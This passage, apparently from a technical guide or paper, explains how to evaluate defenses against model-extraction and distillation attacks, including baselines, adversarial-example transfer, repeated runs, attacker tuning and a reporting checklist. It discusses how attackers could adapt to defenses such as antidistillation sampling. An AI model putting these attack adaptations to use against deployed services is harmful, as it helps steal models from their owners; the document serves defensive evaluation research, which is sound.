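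The defense does help against reconnaissance, because it removes about two thirds of the gain in fidelity and in transferability. The scores also limit how often each model can repeat the victim's mistakes, which occur on 10% of the inputs. The clean copy repeats them on 4% to 7% of all inputs, the defended copy on at most 2%, and the no-theft model on at least 2%. The defended copy is therefore no better a guide to the victim's mistakes than the no-theft model, whose owner never queried the victim.

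The owner can't claim from this that the victim is safe from adversarial examples, because 55% of those that fool the defended copy also fool the victim. Even a defense that removed the whole gain from theft would leave a transfer rate of 52%, because the attacker could use the no-theft model. An owner who finds 52% unacceptable needs to make the victim more robust.

Averaging the three shares would give 47%, which describes neither attacker. The shares also leave out the burden on customers, so they can rank two defenses only if that burden is about the same for both.

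A fixed requirement can change the verdict. If buyers won't accept a classifier below 85%, the defended copy can't be sold, even though the defense removed only an eighth of the gain. An evaluator who knows of such a requirement should state it before the experiment, because afterwards it is too easy to find one that falls between the scores with and without the defense.

To calculate what share of the accuracy gained through theft a defense removes, an evaluator needs the starting model's score before the theft. Liu and colleagues don't report that score for their benchmark, in which antidistillation sampling lowered the QEDKS copy's accuracy from 63.34% to 59.83%. The defense removed 42% of the gain if the starting model scored 55% on those tasks, but 81% if it scored 59%.

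### When the copy is worse than no theft

A defended copy can score below the no-theft baseline, which makes the formula give more than 100%. On the MATH problems, Allouah and colleagues' passive copy fell from 15.2% to 9.0% under antidistillation sampling. A model trained on only the problems and their final answers, which an attacker can get from MATH without the victim, scored 11.25%. With these scores, the formula gives 157%.

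A rational attacker would discard the stolen answers and use the 11.25% model, so only 3.95 of the 6.2 points lost count as protection. When the defended score is lower than the no-theft score, an evaluator should use the no-theft score instead, which limits the share to 100%. The money the attacker wasted on queries should be counted as part of the attack's cost.

In the same experiment, the adaptive attacker's score fell from 15.3% to 13.5%, so the defense removed 44% of that attacker's gain. A score below the no-theft baseline is often a sign that the attack was naive. When Libon and colleagues tested the same defense on easier problems, deleting repeated text was enough to bring the copies back above the starting model's score.

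Sometimes the attacker needs to discard only part of the data. Shafran and colleagues modified victim models to give false but consistent answers when they weren't confident. The attackers had some of the victim's training data and added many queries from other sources. In most tests, the modification pushed the copies' accuracy close to or below what the attackers could get from the training data alone. Such an attacker should drop the additional queries and keep the rest. The smaller attack's score is then the floor, and it is probably higher than the no-theft baseline.

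A share can also be negative. Liu and colleagues found that DOGe raised the accuracy of the QEDKS copy by 0.43 points. Negative results should stay in the table unchanged, because replacing them with zeros while keeping the positive ones will make a useless defense look slightly effective on average.

### Repeated runs

Accuracy varies between training runs. Suppose the standard deviation is one point. With three runs per condition, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the clean and defended averages is about ±2.3 points, so the two-point fall in accuracy in the invented example could be due to chance. With five runs, the interval is about ±1.5 points, just narrow enough to detect the fall.

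The share removed is less certain than the scores behind it, especially when stealing gained little. If each score in the invented example could be off by one point either way, the share would lie between 0% and 25% for accuracy, 56% and 78% for fidelity, and 38% and 88% for transferability. The verdict on the thief would not change, but the 62.5% for transferability would be only a rough estimate. An evaluator should therefore report an interval for the share itself, computed, for example, by repeatedly resampling the runs and recalculating the share each time.

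More training runs don't help if the test set is too small. On 500 math problems, a model that solves about two thirds has a standard error of 2.1 points from the choice of problems alone. Testing every copy on the same problems reduces the error in the differences between their scores, because a hard problem is usually hard for all of them.

The repeated runs should vary everything that would vary in a real attack, including the choice of queries, the victim's sampled answers and the random start of training. If the owner has to retrain the victim to install the defense, the evaluator also needs several victims. Liu and colleagues used one fixed seed to select queries and run the attacks, and appropriately describe their results as "paired, descriptive comparisons". With only one seed, the many differences of less than one point in their tables can't support a ranking.

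Errors in the clean score affect every defense in a comparison. Jiang compared nine defended copies with a single clean copy, which scored 8.20 for conversation. Replacing 5% of the training answers with wrong ones lowered the score to 7.84, and replacing 30% lowered it only to 7.63. The first few wrong answers may cause most of the harm, or the clean copy may have scored unusually high, which would make the other eight settings look more effective too. It therefore makes sense to repeat the clean condition more often than the others. With nine defenses, it is efficient to run the clean condition about three times as often as each defense.

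### Equal tuning and the strongest attack

Identical training settings can be unfair to the attacker. Jiang trained every copy with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data, so that only the defense would differ. Liu and colleagues also fixed some training settings across attacks and budgets. This keeps the comparison controlled, but settings that work well for clean answers may work badly for noisy ones. An attacker whose copy starts to imitate the noise would try fewer passes or a lower learning rate.

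The evaluator should let the attacker search the same range of settings, with the same number of trials, whether or not the defense is in place. The no-theft model needs the same search, or the theft will look more useful than it was. The attacker should choose settings on validation data, never on the final test. If the victim model labels the validation data, the defense may corrupt those labels and lead the attacker to pick poor settings. That effect is a legitimate part of the defense, but an attacker with even a few hundred true labels could avoid it.

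After tuning, the evaluator should compare the best attack without the defense to the best attack with it. They need not be the same attack. The results of Liu and colleagues show why an average over attacks is a poor replacement:

| Defense | Average change in accuracy over three attacks | Change in the best attack's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | −1.25 points | −3.51 points |
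| DOGe | −0.28 points | +0.43 points |
| Trace Rewriting | −0.57 points | −0.78 points |

The average across attacks makes DOGe look slightly protective, although an attacker who can choose which attack to use would lose nothing. It also understates how well antidistillation sampling protects the victim, because it includes two attacks that gained little from this victim even without a defense.

Choosing the best of many attacks biases the reported score upward. If 20 equally good attacks each have one noisy result, the highest will be too high by luck. To avoid this, the evaluator can pick the best attack from one set of runs and report its score from new runs.

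### What to report about a defense

Oliynyk and colleagues wrote their recommendations for people who design attacks, but most of the advice also suits defenses. An evaluator could report the following, roughly in this order:

1. The attacker's goal, the main metric and the result that would count as success. Fixing these in advance prevents the evaluator from choosing whichever metric favors the defense.
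2. The attacker's data, starting model, query budget and knowledge of the defense, and what the service returns. Results are comparable only if the attackers are.
3. The victim's architecture, starting weights and accuracy, with and without the defense. Only seven of the 47 attack papers state whether the victim was pretrained, and a copy's accuracy means little if readers don't know the victim's.
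4. The name of every dataset and any overlap between them. Overlap with the victim's training data makes the theft easier, and overlap with the test set inflates the scores. Standard test sets should stay whole, because scores on a remnant aren't comparable with other papers.
5. The clean, hard-label and no-theft scores. Without them, readers can't tell protection from a weak attack or a strong starting model.
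6. Accuracy and fidelity for every model, plus transferability and its settings if reconnaissance is a concern. A defense can stop one kind of attacker and not another.
7. Scores at several query budgets. A single budget can't show whether the defense limits the copy or only delays it.
8. The cost to customers at the same strength setting that produced the defended scores. Otherwise a paper could combine the protection of a strong setting with the cost of a weak one.
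9. Every attack tried, including adaptive ones, with the amount of tuning for each. Readers need this to judge whether the strongest attack was strong enough.
10. The effect of each part of the defense on its own. A complicated defense may owe all its protection to one simple part, such as rounding.
11. The number of runs, what varied between them, and intervals for the scores and the shares.
12. The tasks and attacks on which the defense failed. An owner needs to know them before relying on it, and other researchers can avoid repeating the work.
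13. The code, the settings and, where possible, the released outputs. Other researchers can then try new attacks on the same data without paying for the queries again.
14. Results on a live service, if its owner agrees. Real services limit and process queries in ways that a laboratory copy may not. If the test reveals a serious weakness, the owner should hear of it before publication.

### Errors that show in a published table

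Many evaluation errors leave signs in the results table, so a reader can often spot them without the code.

| Sign in the table | Likely error |
|---|---|
| The results include a clean copy but no starting model or model trained on true labels, as in Jiang's main table | The evaluator never measured what the attacker could have had without stealing |
| The defended copy scores below the starting model | The reported effect includes harm to a copy that the attacker would discard |
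| The defended copy is no better than guessing, for example 10% with ten classes | The attacker trained on obviously spoiled answers and never adapted |
| The clean copy scores far below published results for the same attack | The attack was badly implemented or poorly tuned |
| A stronger setting protects less than a weaker one, as when the math scores of Jiang's copies went from 66.0% to 63.4% to 69.4% with heavier paraphrasing | The differences are mostly noise |
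| Scores have two decimals but no intervals | The evaluator may have run each condition only once |
| The victim's accuracy differs between rows | The defenses have different costs, so their protection isn't comparable |
| The main result is an average over attacks or skills | One attack may still work, or one skill may have no protection |
| The only metric is accuracy, but the conclusion mentions adversarial examples | The evidence is about theft and the claim is about reconnaissance |
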